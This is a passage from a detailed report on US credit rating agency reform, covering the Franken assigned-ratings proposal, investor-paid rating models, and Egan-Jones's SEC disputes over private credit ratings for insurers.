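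The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that also disliked the existing system, told the SEC that assigning raters through a board was a well-intentioned answer to a real problem, but so highly engineered that it was bound to be vulnerable to unintended consequences. It preferred to let outside firms challenge a rating before the Federal Reserve. If the Fed upheld the challenge, the bond would carry the maximum capital charge until an agency issued a rating that survived scrutiny. A successful challenge would build the challenger's reputation at the agency's expense, and no official would have to choose the agency in advance. But somebody would have to pay for the challenger's analysis, and even with free access to deal data under Rule 17g-5, competing agencies had published almost no ratings of their own.

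Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer, labour and civil rights groups, by contrast wanted the SEC to explore more sweeping reforms of the agencies' conflicts of interest. Its *AFR comment to SEC re "Franken Amendment" on Credit Rating Agencies* (2011) also asked the SEC to address weaknesses in the agencies' professional standards, which it blamed on their pursuit of issuers' business.

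### Who would be liable

DBRS complained that the amendment offered no remedy to anyone the board harmed. An agency that the board wrongly refused to qualify could not appeal, an issuer that lost a sale through the board's delay could not recover its losses, and investors had only the disclaimer. DBRS also questioned whether forcing a bank to deal with an agency chosen by the government might violate the Fifth Amendment, either by taking property without compensation or by being arbitrary enough to violate due process. It did not press the point because it thought the practical problems were enough to defeat the plan.

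The amendment would have left the agencies' legal obligations, and so their liability, unchanged. In practice these obligations were weaker than Congress had intended, because the agencies had avoided liability for negligence by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in registration documents. Parsont took this as evidence that agencies would use any way out that a reform left them. Franken's amendment left two, since an agency could decline to apply for qualified status and a qualified agency could decline any particular deal.

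The second could have caused trouble when investors were nervous. An issuer could buy further ratings only after it had received an initial one, so if every qualified agency turned down a novel or risky deal, the bank could not pay any agency to rate it. That might be the right result for a bond that nobody understands, and the published reasons for refusal would have given investors information they never get today. But a sound, unusual deal could have failed the same way.

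### Ratings the issuer could still buy

The SEC's staff doubted that the amendment would do much to reduce the issuer-pays conflict, because issuers could still shop for ratings to supplement the assigned one. An assigned agency might also rate generously in the hope that the issuer would hire it for those additional ratings, or to rate its corporate bonds, which the amendment did not cover.

Whether shopping would survive depends on how buyers treat the assigned rating. In the earlier example, a tranche needs 20% subordination and the agencies' estimates have errors of 3 points. Suppose there are four agencies, the board assigns one, and the issuer consults the other three and hires the most lenient.

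| What buyers require | Average subordination |
|---|---|
| Two AAA ratings, both from agencies the issuer picked | 19.1% |
| The assigned AAA rating and one more | 20.5% |
| One AAA rating from any agency | 17.5% |

If buyers insist on an AAA from the assigned agency, shopping gains the issuer nothing, since the stricter of the two figures sets the size of the tranche. If they accept an AAA from any agency, the issuer can use the lowest of the three estimates it collected, and the board has done little more than make a second opinion available. The amendment could have removed this dependence on buyers by barring a structured bond from being called AAA unless the assigned agency agreed, but it contained no such rule.

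DBRS thought that investors would look mainly to the initial rating when a deal closed, so the right to sell additional ratings would be a "hollow prize" for agencies outside the qualified group. This objection and the staff's concern about issuers shopping for additional ratings can't both be strong, because issuers gain little from shopping if additional ratings are worth little, and unqualified agencies still have a business if they are worth a lot.

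The amendment could also have undone some existing transparency. DBRS argued that Rule 17g-5 would no longer require deal data to be shared with competing agencies, because the rule covered only initial ratings and only agencies with an issuer-pays conflict. The loss would have been small, because the agencies made little use of the data.

### The study, the roundtable and later attempts

SEC staff published the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* on December 18, 2012, five months late. The commissioners expressed no view on its findings. According to Orrick's summary, the report set out the costs and benefits of establishing an assignment system, modifying the Rule 17g-5 program, or adopting another way of paying agencies. The third option included several models in which investors would pay for ratings or decide which agencies got the fees. The staff did not choose among the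 three options and recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss them.

The SEC held the roundtable at its headquarters on May 14, 2013. More than 25 people from rating agencies, companies, universities, law firms and advocacy groups took part, according to Carrier Management. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page lists three panels, on assignment, on unsolicited ratings and on other alternatives to the issuer-pays model.

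The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* included an idea that needed no board. An issuer could hire any agency, provided that the bond had at least as much protection as the second-lowest quote called for. This would limit shopping while still letting issuers hire the agencies that investors' mandates required. The protection would be the same as in a market that requires two ratings, so it would also weaken as the issuer asked more agencies for quotes. The rule would do nothing about catering, since agencies that had all lowered their standards would give low quotes. Somebody would also have to check that the issuer had reported every quote.

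Other questions on the agenda were whether issuers should disclose every agency they had approached and whether a flat fee would reduce the temptation to inflate ratings.

During the study, Franken wrote to the SEC that he still recommended the board but was open to similar proposals that would reduce conflicts of interest. In July 2013, two months after the roundtable, he and Senator Wicker wrote to the SEC's new head, Mary Jo White. They argued that every further day under the existing system posed an unacceptable risk to the economy. The SEC did not respond with an assignment rule. Section 939F remained law, and Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) includes its instruction to study the subject.

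The idea came up again in 2020, when an SEC advisory committee on the bond market looked at the agencies' conflicts of interest. A working document from the SEC (2020) reviewed the 2012 study and the roundtable for the committee. The committee's subcommittee on credit ratings chose milder measures. According to Financial Advisor's *Bond Market's Toughest Problems Go Unresolved*, it wanted agencies to disclose more, issuers to explain how they picked their agencies, and investors in publicly issued bonds to vote on whether to ratify the issuer's choice of agencies. The columnist thought the package would change almost nothing of substance and found the vote puzzling.

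The vote resembles shareholders' approval of a company's auditor. Shareholders usually lose if the accounts are wrong, so they have some reason to want a strict auditor. But bondholders already own the bond when they vote on the issuer's choice of agency, and rejecting that choice could bring in a stricter agency that lowers the bond's grade and price.

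## Raters paid by investors: how the model works and how its ratings compare

Franken's board would have stopped issuers from choosing their raters, but issuers would still have paid for the ratings. When an agency sells its ratings to investors, the issuer neither chooses the agency nor pays it. Every agency worked this way until the 1970s, and a few firms kept or revived the model afterwards. Their ratings seem to warn of trouble earlier than issuer-paid ratings, but these firms have struggled to earn enough from investors.

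### How a subscription agency works

In its order on the agency Kroll, the SEC described a subscriber-paid agency as one that earns its revenue by restricting access to its ratings to paying subscribers. The work usually goes as follows:

1. The agency picks companies or bonds that its customers own or might buy. No issuer has to ask for a rating or agree to one.
2. Analysts work from public material such as accounts, regulatory filings, market prices and news. The issuer doesn't have to meet them or answer questions.
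3. The agency sends the rating, and any later change, to its subscribers, who are mostly fund managers, banks, insurers and traders.
4. Everyone else waits. The SEC makes registered agencies publish their rating histories, but only after two years if the issuer did not pay, compared with one year if it did.

Subscribers to an investor-paid agency see its bad grades, and an issuer cannot suppress one by hiring another agency. But the agency gets less information from issuers. From 2000 to 2010, an SEC rule against selective disclosure let companies show unpublished forecasts to rating agencies, but only to those that made their ratings public. A subscription agency would have needed a confidentiality agreement to see them.

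Lack of access matters even more in structured finance, because a rater that gets its data after the sale can monitor the bonds but cannot influence the size of the tranches. Rule 17g-5 lets registered agencies see the data earlier, but they have hardly used the rule.

Investors can still learn something from an outsider's ratings. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) studies John Moody's 1909 manual, which came out before any regulation or mandate referred to ratings. Bond yields moved in response to the manual, and the gap in knowledge between better- and worse-informed investors narrowed.

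### Why investors pay too little

Take an invented $500 million bond that 50 investors might buy in equal parts of $10 million. There is a 1% chance that the bond is much worse than it looks and will lose 40% of its value, and a careful rating would catch half of such cases before the sale. The rating is then worth

$10 million × 1% × 40% × 50% = $20,000

to each investor, and $1 million to all of them. If it costs $400,000 to produce, the group would gain $600,000 by buying it, but no single investor would pay for it.

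An agency can divide the cost among *n* subscribers and charge each one $400,000 / *n*. But a letter grade is easy to pass on, and the price of the bond may reveal it once subscribers start to trade. If a non-subscriber has a chance *q* of learning the rating in time for free, subscribing is worthwhile only when

(1 − *q*) × $20,000 ≥ $400,000 / *n*.

| Subscribers | Price each must pay | Highest chance of a leak at which they still subscribe |
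|---|---|---|
| 50 | $8,000 | 60% |
| 40 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 30 | $13,333 | 33% |
| 20 | $20,000 | 0% |

The service can collapse if investors free-ride, using leaked ratings instead of paying for them. If the chance of a leak is 40%, a subscription is worth $12,000, and the agency needs at least 34 subscribers to cover its costs. With 33, it has to charge more than $12,000, so more subscribers leave and the price rises again.

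The agency must therefore keep its ratings from non-subscribers, although this is wasteful because telling one more investor would cost it nothing. Investors will pay for a rating that everyone will know next month only if they get it early, so a subscription agency also has a strong reason to change its ratings quickly.

Bundling makes it easier to fund ratings through subscriptions. One subscription can cover thousands of bonds, as Moody's manuals did, and the analysis of a large company serves many bondholders for years. A structured deal is a one-off that may have only a few dozen buyers, so its rating is harder to fund this way.

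### S&P before and after 1974

S&P began charging companies for bond ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, sold between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

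The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It lowered yields by roughly 0.10 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond of about $51 million. Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy or in borrower quality cannot explain the result.

S&P might have raised its ratings to please issuers, or because issuers that paid also gave it more information. Jiang and colleagues favour the first explanation. In the published version, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), they report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

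*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports the second explanation. It found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid agencies. This suggests that the higher ratings were better informed.

The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found isn't conclusive, because private information is also most useful for judging weak companies. Both findings may be right, since an agency can get better at ranking borrowers and still rate all of them a little too high.

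### Egan-Jones and Rapid Ratings against the large agencies

Later studies compare issuer-paid agencies with two newer firms that sold ratings to investors. Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman (2006) compared Egan-Jones's ratings of companies with Moody's. Egan-Jones generally changed its ratings earlier, and its changes followed news about the companies more closely, even though Moody's had better access to the companies' managers and so to private information.

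The two firms differed in regulatory status as well as in who paid them. Moody's was a recognized agency whose grades appeared in regulations and contracts, while the SEC did not register Egan-Jones until 2007. Beaver and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to how the ratings were used, since an agency has reason to be cautious when its downgrades can force investors to sell. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which uses ratings from 1997 to 2007, instead treats the source of payment as the key distinction. The two explanations are hard to separate with data from before Egan-Jones's registration, because the firm differed from Moody's in both respects.

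Strobl and Xia's comparison of Egan-Jones's ratings with S&P's bears more directly on payment. S&P was more likely to rate a company higher than Egan-Jones did when S&P had more to gain from pleasing the company, for example when the company had a lot of short-term debt and would soon need more ratings. Official recognition cannot easily explain this pattern, because S&P was a recognized agency for every company in the comparison.

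Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) similarly compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which sold subscribers ratings that a statistical model produced from companies' accounts. Rapid Ratings lowered its grades earlier on companies that later defaulted, while Moody's grades were more stable. But the two agencies differed in method as well as in who paid them. An issuer-paid agency could run a similar model, so the result doesn't prove that charging investors made Rapid Ratings quicker to downgrade.

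Xia (2014) studied how an investor-paid agency affects its competitors by comparing S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Once Egan-Jones did, S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk and its rating changes became more informative to investors. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation. Becker and Milbourn, by contrast, reported that ratings from Fitch's two larger competitors became less informative as Fitch grew. Fitch competed with them for the same issuers, whereas Egan-Jones could damage S&P's reputation but couldn't take its clients.

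But Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random. It probably started with those its subscribers were asking about, and S&P may have been watching the same companies more closely anyway. If Egan-Jones's coverage did improve S&P's ratings, it made free-riding worse, because everyone who used S&P's ratings benefited from work that only Egan-Jones's subscribers paid for.

### Early warnings and steady grades

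An agency that changes its ratings quickly will catch more defaults and raise more false alarms. Suppose an investor holds a $100 bond from each of 1,000 companies, 15 of which will default and lose $40 each. One agency downgrades 60 companies to junk in advance, including 12 of the 15. A steadier agency downgrades 20, including 8 of the 15. The investor sells every downgraded bond at a cost of *x* dollars. Following the quick agency costs

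3 × 40 + 60*x*,

and following the steady one costs

7 × 40 + 20*x*.

The quick agency is the better guide if selling costs less than $4 per $100. A trader in widely held bonds normally pays much less than that. An insurer or fund that has to sell a junk bond when many others are selling could lose more, so it may reasonably prefer ratings that rarely change. How quickly ratings should change therefore depends partly on what subscribers want, and we cannot determine from the studies which kind of rating regulations should use.

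They also do not cover structured products, where shopping and catering seem to have done the most damage. When the SEC began its study of assigned ratings in 2011, it asked whether any data showed that issuer-paid agencies gave structured bonds higher initial ratings than subscriber-paid agencies did. Realpoint, which specialized in commercial mortgages, was almost the only subscriber-paid agency rating structured bonds at that time.

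Having investors pay for ratings might help more with structured bonds than with corporate bonds, since a few arrangers bring raters so much of that business. But an outsider knows much less about a new loan pool than about a listed company. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### LACE and Realpoint turn to issuers

The number of subscription agencies fell just as interest in the model was growing. *SEC report on credit rating agencies* (Hamilton, 2011) summarized the SEC's finding that seven of the ten registered agencies worked mainly for issuers, and that two of the other three had recently moved towards issuer-paid work, apparently in asset-backed securities.

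Those two were LACE Financial and Realpoint, both of which changed owners in 2010. LACE became Kroll (the KBRA of earlier sections), and Morningstar bought Realpoint. According to the SEC (2012), Morningstar then set up an issuer-paid service for initial ratings of commercial mortgage bonds. Kroll also decided to add an issuer-paid service.

Each move ran into the SEC's 10% limit on revenue from a single client. Few arrangers sell commercial mortgage bonds, so a small agency that won business from one of them could easily exceed the limit. The SEC exempted Kroll in 2011 and Morningstar in 2012 and extended each exemption twice, justifying these decisions as a way to increase competition. Both firms had said the rule would substantially constrain their ability to compete with the large agencies, as the SEC (2026) recounted when it refused Egan-Jones a similar exemption.

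The firms objected to the 10% rule, not to subscriptions as such, but they needed an exemption only because they had decided they could grow faster by serving issuers. Kroll's later growth in asset-backed ratings showed they were right. To get more competitors into structured finance, the SEC had suspended a limit on issuers' influence for the agencies that could least afford to lose a large arranger.

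Subscription agencies had also objected to the SEC's rules. In *Competition in the Credit Rating Industry*, a statement for the SEC's 2009 roundtable on behalf of Rapid Ratings, Gellert and Caragata complained of mixed signals about how the rules would treat small and subscriber-paid agencies, and listed this first among the obstacles to competition.

Small raters can depend too heavily on one client under either model. When Realpoint registered in 2008, a single client that had paid for a rating had supplied more than 10% of its revenue the year before, and the SEC required Realpoint to disclose this.

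### Making every user pay

Several economists and investors have proposed ways to charge the free riders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described five alternative payment models in *Action Needed to Improve Rating Agency Registration Program and Performance-Related Disclosures* (2010). One was a random assignment scheme close to Franken's, and the other four gave investors a larger role.

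| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned agency | The issuer | The issuer, but one of its two agencies must belong to investors |
| Stand-alone agency | Buyers and sellers, through a fee on new bonds and later trades | Not specified |
| Designation | The issuer, through an administrator | Bondholders, who divide the fee among the agencies |
| User-pay | Everyone with a rated bond or contract in their audited accounts | Users, who must sign a contract with the agency |

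Under the investor-owned model, large institutional investors would control a rating agency. Other agencies could publish an issuer-paid rating only if the issuer had also paid the investors' agency for one. The two ratings would come out together, so the issuer could not hide the stricter one. But the proposal did not limit the number of investor-owned agencies, and if there were several, an issuer might shop among those too.

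A fee on trades could be very small. Suppose the $500 million bond from the earlier example lasts ten years and a fifth of it changes hands each year. The initial sale and later trades then total $1.5 billion, and a fee of about $27 per $100,000 would cover a $400,000 rating. The stand-alone model would also pay the agency throughout the life of the bond, which gives it a reason to keep monitoring. But the agency would earn more from bonds that trade often, so it would profit when a rating change led many investors to sell and earn little from bonds that insurers hold to maturity.

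The designation model would let every registered agency rate every deal. The issuer would have to give its data to all interested agencies. Each quarter, bondholders would direct the fee, in proportion to their holdings, to the agencies whose research they found useful. This would fund the unsolicited ratings that Rule 17g-5 failed to produce. The model's weakness is that investors who decided against buying the bond after reading a harsh rating would have no say in who was paid, even though they benefited most from the rating.

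The user-pay model would enforce payment through auditors, who could not sign a company's accounts until it had paid for the ratings it relied on. It would charge people who bet against a bond as well as those who own it, but it would also make auditors collect fees for another industry. Like designation, it would collect nothing from investors who decided against buying a bond because of its bad rating.

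Investors who pay for ratings can also press for higher ones, which is the kind of pressure this model is meant to remove. GAO noted that a subscriber whose guidelines allow only investment-grade bonds could press an agency to upgrade a bond the subscriber wants to keep. This conflict has become important for Egan-Jones.

China has tried something close to pooled funding. In 2010 the trade association for its interbank bond market set up an investor-paid agency, China Bond Rating, on behalf of the association's members. The agency's grades have generally been lower than those of China's issuer-paid agencies. That is probably an improvement, because most issuers in the market have very high ratings. But lower grades are not necessarily more accurate, and the association also helps to regulate the market.

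### Why the proposals went nowhere

GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (January 2012) lists seven models for paying raters. The additions to the list included one in which creditors would pool money to buy ratings. Nobody had put any of the seven into practice. Some of their inventors told GAO that they had little reason to work out the details because regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to take an interest. The SEC was studying alternative payment models at the time but contacted the inventors only after GAO recommended it.

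Some of the comment letters the SEC received favoured Franken's board, but slightly more opposed adopting any of the models. The opponents worried about the cost and expected new conflicts of interest to replace the old ones.

Free-riding also makes these schemes hard to start voluntarily. An investor that joins a pool pays for information that outsiders will use, and an issuer has no reason to fund an agency it cannot influence. GAO concluded that the SEC or Congress would probably have to order any change, and it was unclear how much the SEC could do without a new law. In November 2019 the SEC's bond market advisory committee held a panel on other ways to pay agencies. The panel's briefing paper, the SEC's *Background Information* (2019), listed the same seven models GAO had catalogued nearly eight years earlier.

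## Egan-Jones and private credit: when the paying investor wants a high grade

Egan-Jones is the best-known investor-paid rating agency. The studies that found its ratings quicker than those of the large agencies used data from years when it sold subscriptions to many readers. The firm now concentrates on private credit, meaning loans that insurers and funds make directly to borrowers. Its clients include insurers, whose capital charges depend on the grade.

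### A registration won and lost

Egan-Jones began in 1995. The firm says it warned about Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers before the large agencies did (Egan-Jones, 2026), but it chose these examples itself, and a list of successes leaves out any false alarms. The comparison with Moody's by Beaver and colleagues is better evidence that the firm was generally early, though it doesn't confirm each of the three cases.

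The SEC registered Egan-Jones in December 2007 to rate financial institutions, insurers and companies, and a year later added asset-backed and government securities. In its application for the second group, the firm claimed to have 150 ratings of asset-backed issuers and 50 of governments, and to have rated both continuously since 1995. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), the firm had issued no such ratings before it applied. The SEC also found that the firm had violated rules on record-keeping and conflicts of interest.

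Egan-Jones and its founder, Sean Egan, settled with the SEC in January 2013 without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC revoked the firm's registration for asset-backed and government securities and allowed it to reapply after 18 months. Risk.net's *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC* reported that no agency had lost its registered status before. The bar did not end automatically, and the firm still lacked both registrations in October 2026.

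Fox Business' *The Curious Case of the SEC vs. Egan-Jones* raised the possibility that the SEC was retaliating, because it began its investigation after Egan-Jones became the first agency to downgrade US government debt. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. The main charge concerned statements the firm made in 2008, well before the downgrade, and the SEC could check them against the firm's own records.

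### Why an insurer may want a flattering grade

In 2004 the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, stopped requiring insurers to submit a bond to its own analysts if a registered agency had rated it. The agency's rating now converts automatically into an NAIC "designation", which determines how much capital the insurer must hold.

Suppose an insurer owns $1 billion of private loans and must hold 3% capital against loans rated one notch below investment grade, but only 1.3% against loans rated three notches higher (these charges are invented). The higher rating cuts the required capital from $30 million to $13 million. If shareholders expect a 10% return on capital, the insurer saves $1.7 million a year, although the loans are no safer. State rules also limit how much insurers can invest in riskier assets, so a higher rating may let the insurer buy more such loans.

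The insurer still loses money if a loan defaults, so it wants to know the true risk. But its own analysts can estimate that risk, and it can use the agency's rating only to satisfy the regulator. Much of the harm from a generous rating falls on policyholders, whose claims depend on the insurer having enough capital, and who do not choose the agency or see the rating. This weakens the usual argument for investor-paid ratings, which is that whoever pays for a rating suffers when it is wrong.

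Subscriptions weaken this conflict because subscribers have different interests. One may want an upgrade to keep a bond, while another may want a reason to sell. But a private rating usually has a single client, which picks the agency, pays it and receives the report. An insurer that dislikes the grade can ask another agency, so it can shop for a rating as an issuer does, even though it is an investor.

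Not all of Egan-Jones's private clients are investors of this kind. The firm's website, as the SEC quoted it in March 2026, describes them as banks, asset managers and other institutions "seeking to raise capital in the private credit markets". An asset manager that arranges a loan and sells it to insurers gains from a high grade much as an issuer does.

Private ratings rose from 25% of the filings the NAIC reviewed in 2023 (3,879 of 15,549) to 42% in 2024 (8,229 of 19,443), according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use. Egan-Jones rated more than 3,000 private credit investments in 2024 with about 20 analysts, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That is about 150 per analyst, or three a week. Some loans are simple or resemble earlier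 ones, but this pace leaves little time for difficult ones.

### The 10% limit

SEC rules forbid a registered rating agency to issue or maintain a rating ordered by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last fiscal year. Revenue from any service counts, not just ratings. The SEC allows some conflicts of interest if agencies disclose and manage them, but it prohibits this one outright. It reasoned in 2007 that an agency could hardly remain impartial towards a client whose departure would cost it so much income.

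If all the other clients together pay *R*, one client reaches the limit when it pays

*R* / 9.

An agency with $12.6 million in other revenue can therefore take up to $1.4 million from a single client. At a hypothetical fee of $20,000 per private rating, the client would reach the limit with 70 ratings. A large agency could rate thousands of loans for one insurer and remain far below its limit.

If an agency exceeds the limit one year, then the next year it cannot issue new ratings for that client or maintain the client's existing ones. This also hurts the client, because the NAIC's exemption requires a current, monitored rating.

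Egan-Jones broke the rule in 2018, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022). By August 2017 its own forecasts showed that one client might account for more than 10% of that year's revenue, and by December the client's share was 13.9%. The firm's accounts then listed $538,000 as revenue it might have to refund, exactly the amount above the limit. The SEC found no reasonable basis for expecting anyone to claim a refund. These figures imply total net revenue of about $13.8 million, including about $1.9 million from the client. Egan-Jones issued at least 39 new ratings for the client between January and May 2018 and maintained older ones until at least December.

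### How one client got its A−

The 2022 order also describes how a client obtained a higher grade. In July 2019 the client asked Egan-Jones for a private rating of a real estate deal. A client manager failed to pass on the request, and the client, angry at the delay, threatened to take its business elsewhere. Egan, who headed the ratings group, said he was worried about losing an important client. He called the client and promised the rating that day.

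The rating committee met half an hour before the deadline to consider a proposed BBB+. A senior analyst abstained because the firm lacked information she thought essential. Shortly after the deadline, Egan became chair, another analyst replaced her, and the two approved the BBB+ within minutes.

The client complained that a similar deal had received a rating two notches higher. The firm's policy required clients to support such objections in writing, but this client offered no support and the firm asked for none. Egan told the analyst who had proposed the rating to develop a new rating tool. The same analyst again recommended BBB+, but on August 12 a third committee used the tool to raise the grade to A−, and a manager at the client wrote to his team that they had "finally got the A- rating".

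Researchers had to infer catering in CDO ratings from statistics, but here the SEC had the emails. The case involved one notch on one deal, and the SEC did not decide which grade was right. Egan-Jones and Egan settled this case too without admitting or denying the findings. The firm paid a $1.7 million penalty and gave up $129,000 plus interest, and Egan paid $300,000. The firm also had to keep him out of its ratings and methods.

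The settlement also required Egan-Jones to hire a consultant to review its handling of conflicts. The firm chose and paid the consultant, but SEC staff could reject its choice, and the firm could not dismiss the consultant without the staff's approval. The consultant had to report to the SEC as well as to the firm and could not work for Egan-Jones for two years afterwards. These terms removed most of the usual ways a firm can influence an assessor it chooses and pays. The public, however, would not normally see the consultant's reports.

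### The insurer that wanted more ratings by year end

In November 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for an unusually large number of ratings by the end of the year. Egan-Jones expected the work to raise the insurer's share of its 2025 revenue above 10% and asked the SEC for an exemption. The SEC refused on March 23, 2026.

The SEC's first reason was the firm's record. Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007 and had already settled a case about breaking it, so it should have had procedures to prevent another breach.

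The SEC also distinguished this case from the exemptions it had given Kroll and Morningstar, whose business then depended on the few banks that arrange commercial mortgage bonds. Private credit has many borrowers and lenders, and Egan-Jones already rated a wide range of them. The firm had called the insurer's request unusual and unlikely to recur, presumably to show that an exemption would do little harm. The SEC concluded that because such requests were rare, refusing an exemption would barely affect the firm's growth.

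The third reason was secrecy. Kroll and Morningstar had published their mortgage ratings, and outsiders could usually compare them with other agencies' ratings of the same deals. Egan-Jones typically gives a private rating and its report only to the client. The SEC thought this could increase the risk of undue influence, because other market participants cannot notice and point out a doubtful rating.

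Egan-Jones (2026) replied that the SEC had ignored that most of Egan-Jones's business came from investors, and that investor-paid ratings involve fewer conflicts. It also argued that its revenue was naturally more concentrated because it is a small agency, accounting for only 0.67% of all ratings, and that the refusal stifled competition.

The firm is right that the limit affects small agencies most, and the SEC's order did not discuss whether an investor's influence differs from an issuer's. But the firm's argument is weak when the investor is an insurer, because the insurer's capital charge depends on the grade. The SEC found only that the firm had not justified an exemption from a rule meant to prevent pressure for lenient ratings. It did not find that this insurer had asked for such ratings or that Egan-Jones had offered them.

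### What regulators have decided and what the press has reported

Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (November 2025) reported that SEC enforcement lawyers were examining whether the firm and some of its senior executives had exerted improper commercial influence on ratings. The article relied on unnamed sources, who said the inquiry had begun under the Biden administration. It reported no charges. Egan-Jones said that it took compliance seriously and was in good standing with its regulator.

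The Bermuda Monetary Authority, which supervises many international insurers, left Egan-Jones off its list of recognized agencies in a handbook it issued in December 2025. It had listed the firm in previous years, and the new list kept seven other agencies, including KBRA and DBRS. The authority did not answer requests for comment, so its reasons are unknown. Egan-Jones said it had no clients based in Bermuda and was confident it could resolve the matter.

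The firm had also applied in October 2025 to regain its registration for asset-backed and government securities. To add a class of ratings, an agency must provide certifications from at least two large institutional investors that have used its ratings in that class for at least three years. In its *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), the SEC questioned the validity of these certifications and the date the firm began issuing such ratings. It also asked whether the firm had enough money and managers to produce ratings with integrity, and cited findings from earlier examinations. Egan-Jones (2026) answered that it had made "great strides" in compliance and that Congress wanted more competition.

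The SEC rejected the application on August 12, 2026, after finding that the firm had given inaccurate information about its asset-backed ratings (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*). False information about such ratings had also led to the 2013 bar. Egan-Jones said it had applied at clients' request and expected to address the SEC's concerns. It kept its registration to rate companies, insurers and financial institutions, and the NAIC still recognized it, so insurers could keep using its private ratings of corporate loans.

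On October 7, 2026, Egan-Jones announced that it had hired a former branch chief of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings as senior director of ratings (Jarvis 2026, *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*).

### The NAIC's comparison with its own grades

Other agencies sell private ratings too, and the NAIC tried to measure how generous these ratings are. It compared the grades its Securities Valuation Office had given 109 securities with the private ratings they received in 2023. About 97% got a better grade from the agency, by 2.74 notches on average, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reported that the average gap was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, and that 17 securities moved up to investment grade.

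Fitch, which competes with the smaller agencies, used these numbers to argue that their private ratings were inflated. KBRA objected that the NAIC had examined only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. On May 15, 2025, the NAIC (2025) removed its report from its website for "further editorial work", saying that people could misconstrue or misuse the information. Fitch said it had also relied on 2022 NAIC studies that reached similar conclusions, and it republished its own report four days after the withdrawal. The Royal Gazette found in June 2026 that the NAIC had not issued a new version.

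How the securities got into the sample is a more serious problem than the sample's size, since 109 cases are enough to estimate an average gap of almost three notches. An insurer that already has a grade from the NAIC's office has little reason to pay for a private rating unless it expects a better one. Even if the agencies were no more lenient than the office on average, the securities that switched to private ratings would still tend to get higher grades.

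We can estimate how much of the gap this could explain. Suppose the agencies and the office agree on average, the differences between their grades follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* notches, and insurers switch only when the agency's grade is higher. The switchers then gain about 0.8 × *s* notches on average. A gain of 2.74 notches requires *s* to be about 3.4, so the agency and the office would differ by more than three notches in over a third of all cases. So if the agencies are unbiased, private grades are inconsistent enough that an insurer could gain a great deal by shopping. The office may also be too strict, or know less about the loans than the agency does.

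Later losses are a better test because they do not depend on the office being right. *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a Columbia Business School paper summarized by Private Equity Wire, found that life insurers had to write down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated bonds with similar designations. Insurers also had to hold less capital against the private bonds. KBRA, which sells private ratings, replied that the paper's conclusions about rating inflation and undercapitalized insurers relied on assumptions that went beyond the data. Differences between the borrowers could explain some of the higher losses, but the grades should have captured those differences.

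### The power to challenge a rating

In August 2024 the NAIC gave its office the power to challenge ratings the office considers unreasonable. Before the vote, Risk.net's *NAIC proposal sees insurers snub debt rated by smaller agencies* reported that some insurers were already avoiding such debt, and bankers said this had made it harder for some companies to borrow. According to KBRA's *Private Credit*, the NAIC planned to start using the power in January 2026 but delayed it. The power was operational by August 2026, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026).

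Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, describe the procedure:

1. A state regulator or a member of the office's staff identifies a rating that looks unreasonable, and a committee of the office's experts decides whether to review it.
2. Insurers that hold the security have 45 days to send information, with a possible extension of another 45.
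3. The office analyses the security and assigns its own grade. It can go further only if its grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches.
4. State regulators hear from the insurer, and from the agency if the insurer wishes, and vote on whether to reject the rating.
5. If they reject it, the insurer can use another agency's rating if one exists. Otherwise the office's grade applies.

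An insurer can therefore keep a rating that the office thinks is two notches too high. In the withdrawn study, the average gap at large agencies was also below the three-notch threshold. The last step leaves room for rating shopping, because an insurer with a second generous rating can fall back on it, and regulators would have to challenge that rating separately. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances", so the power's main effect may be to discourage insurers from buying doubtful ratings.

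The NAIC also requires reports on private ratings to contain real analysis, and it has begun to examine the agencies themselves. Any agency registered with the SEC can apply to have its ratings accepted, and Sonnichsen and colleagues acknowledge that there are no other criteria. In 2023, when the NAIC was considering an earlier version of the power to challenge ratings, Egan-Jones's general counsel told Carrier Management that registered agencies already faced a "robust regulatory regime". That regime does not include judging the grades, so it cannot give insurance regulators the assurance they need.

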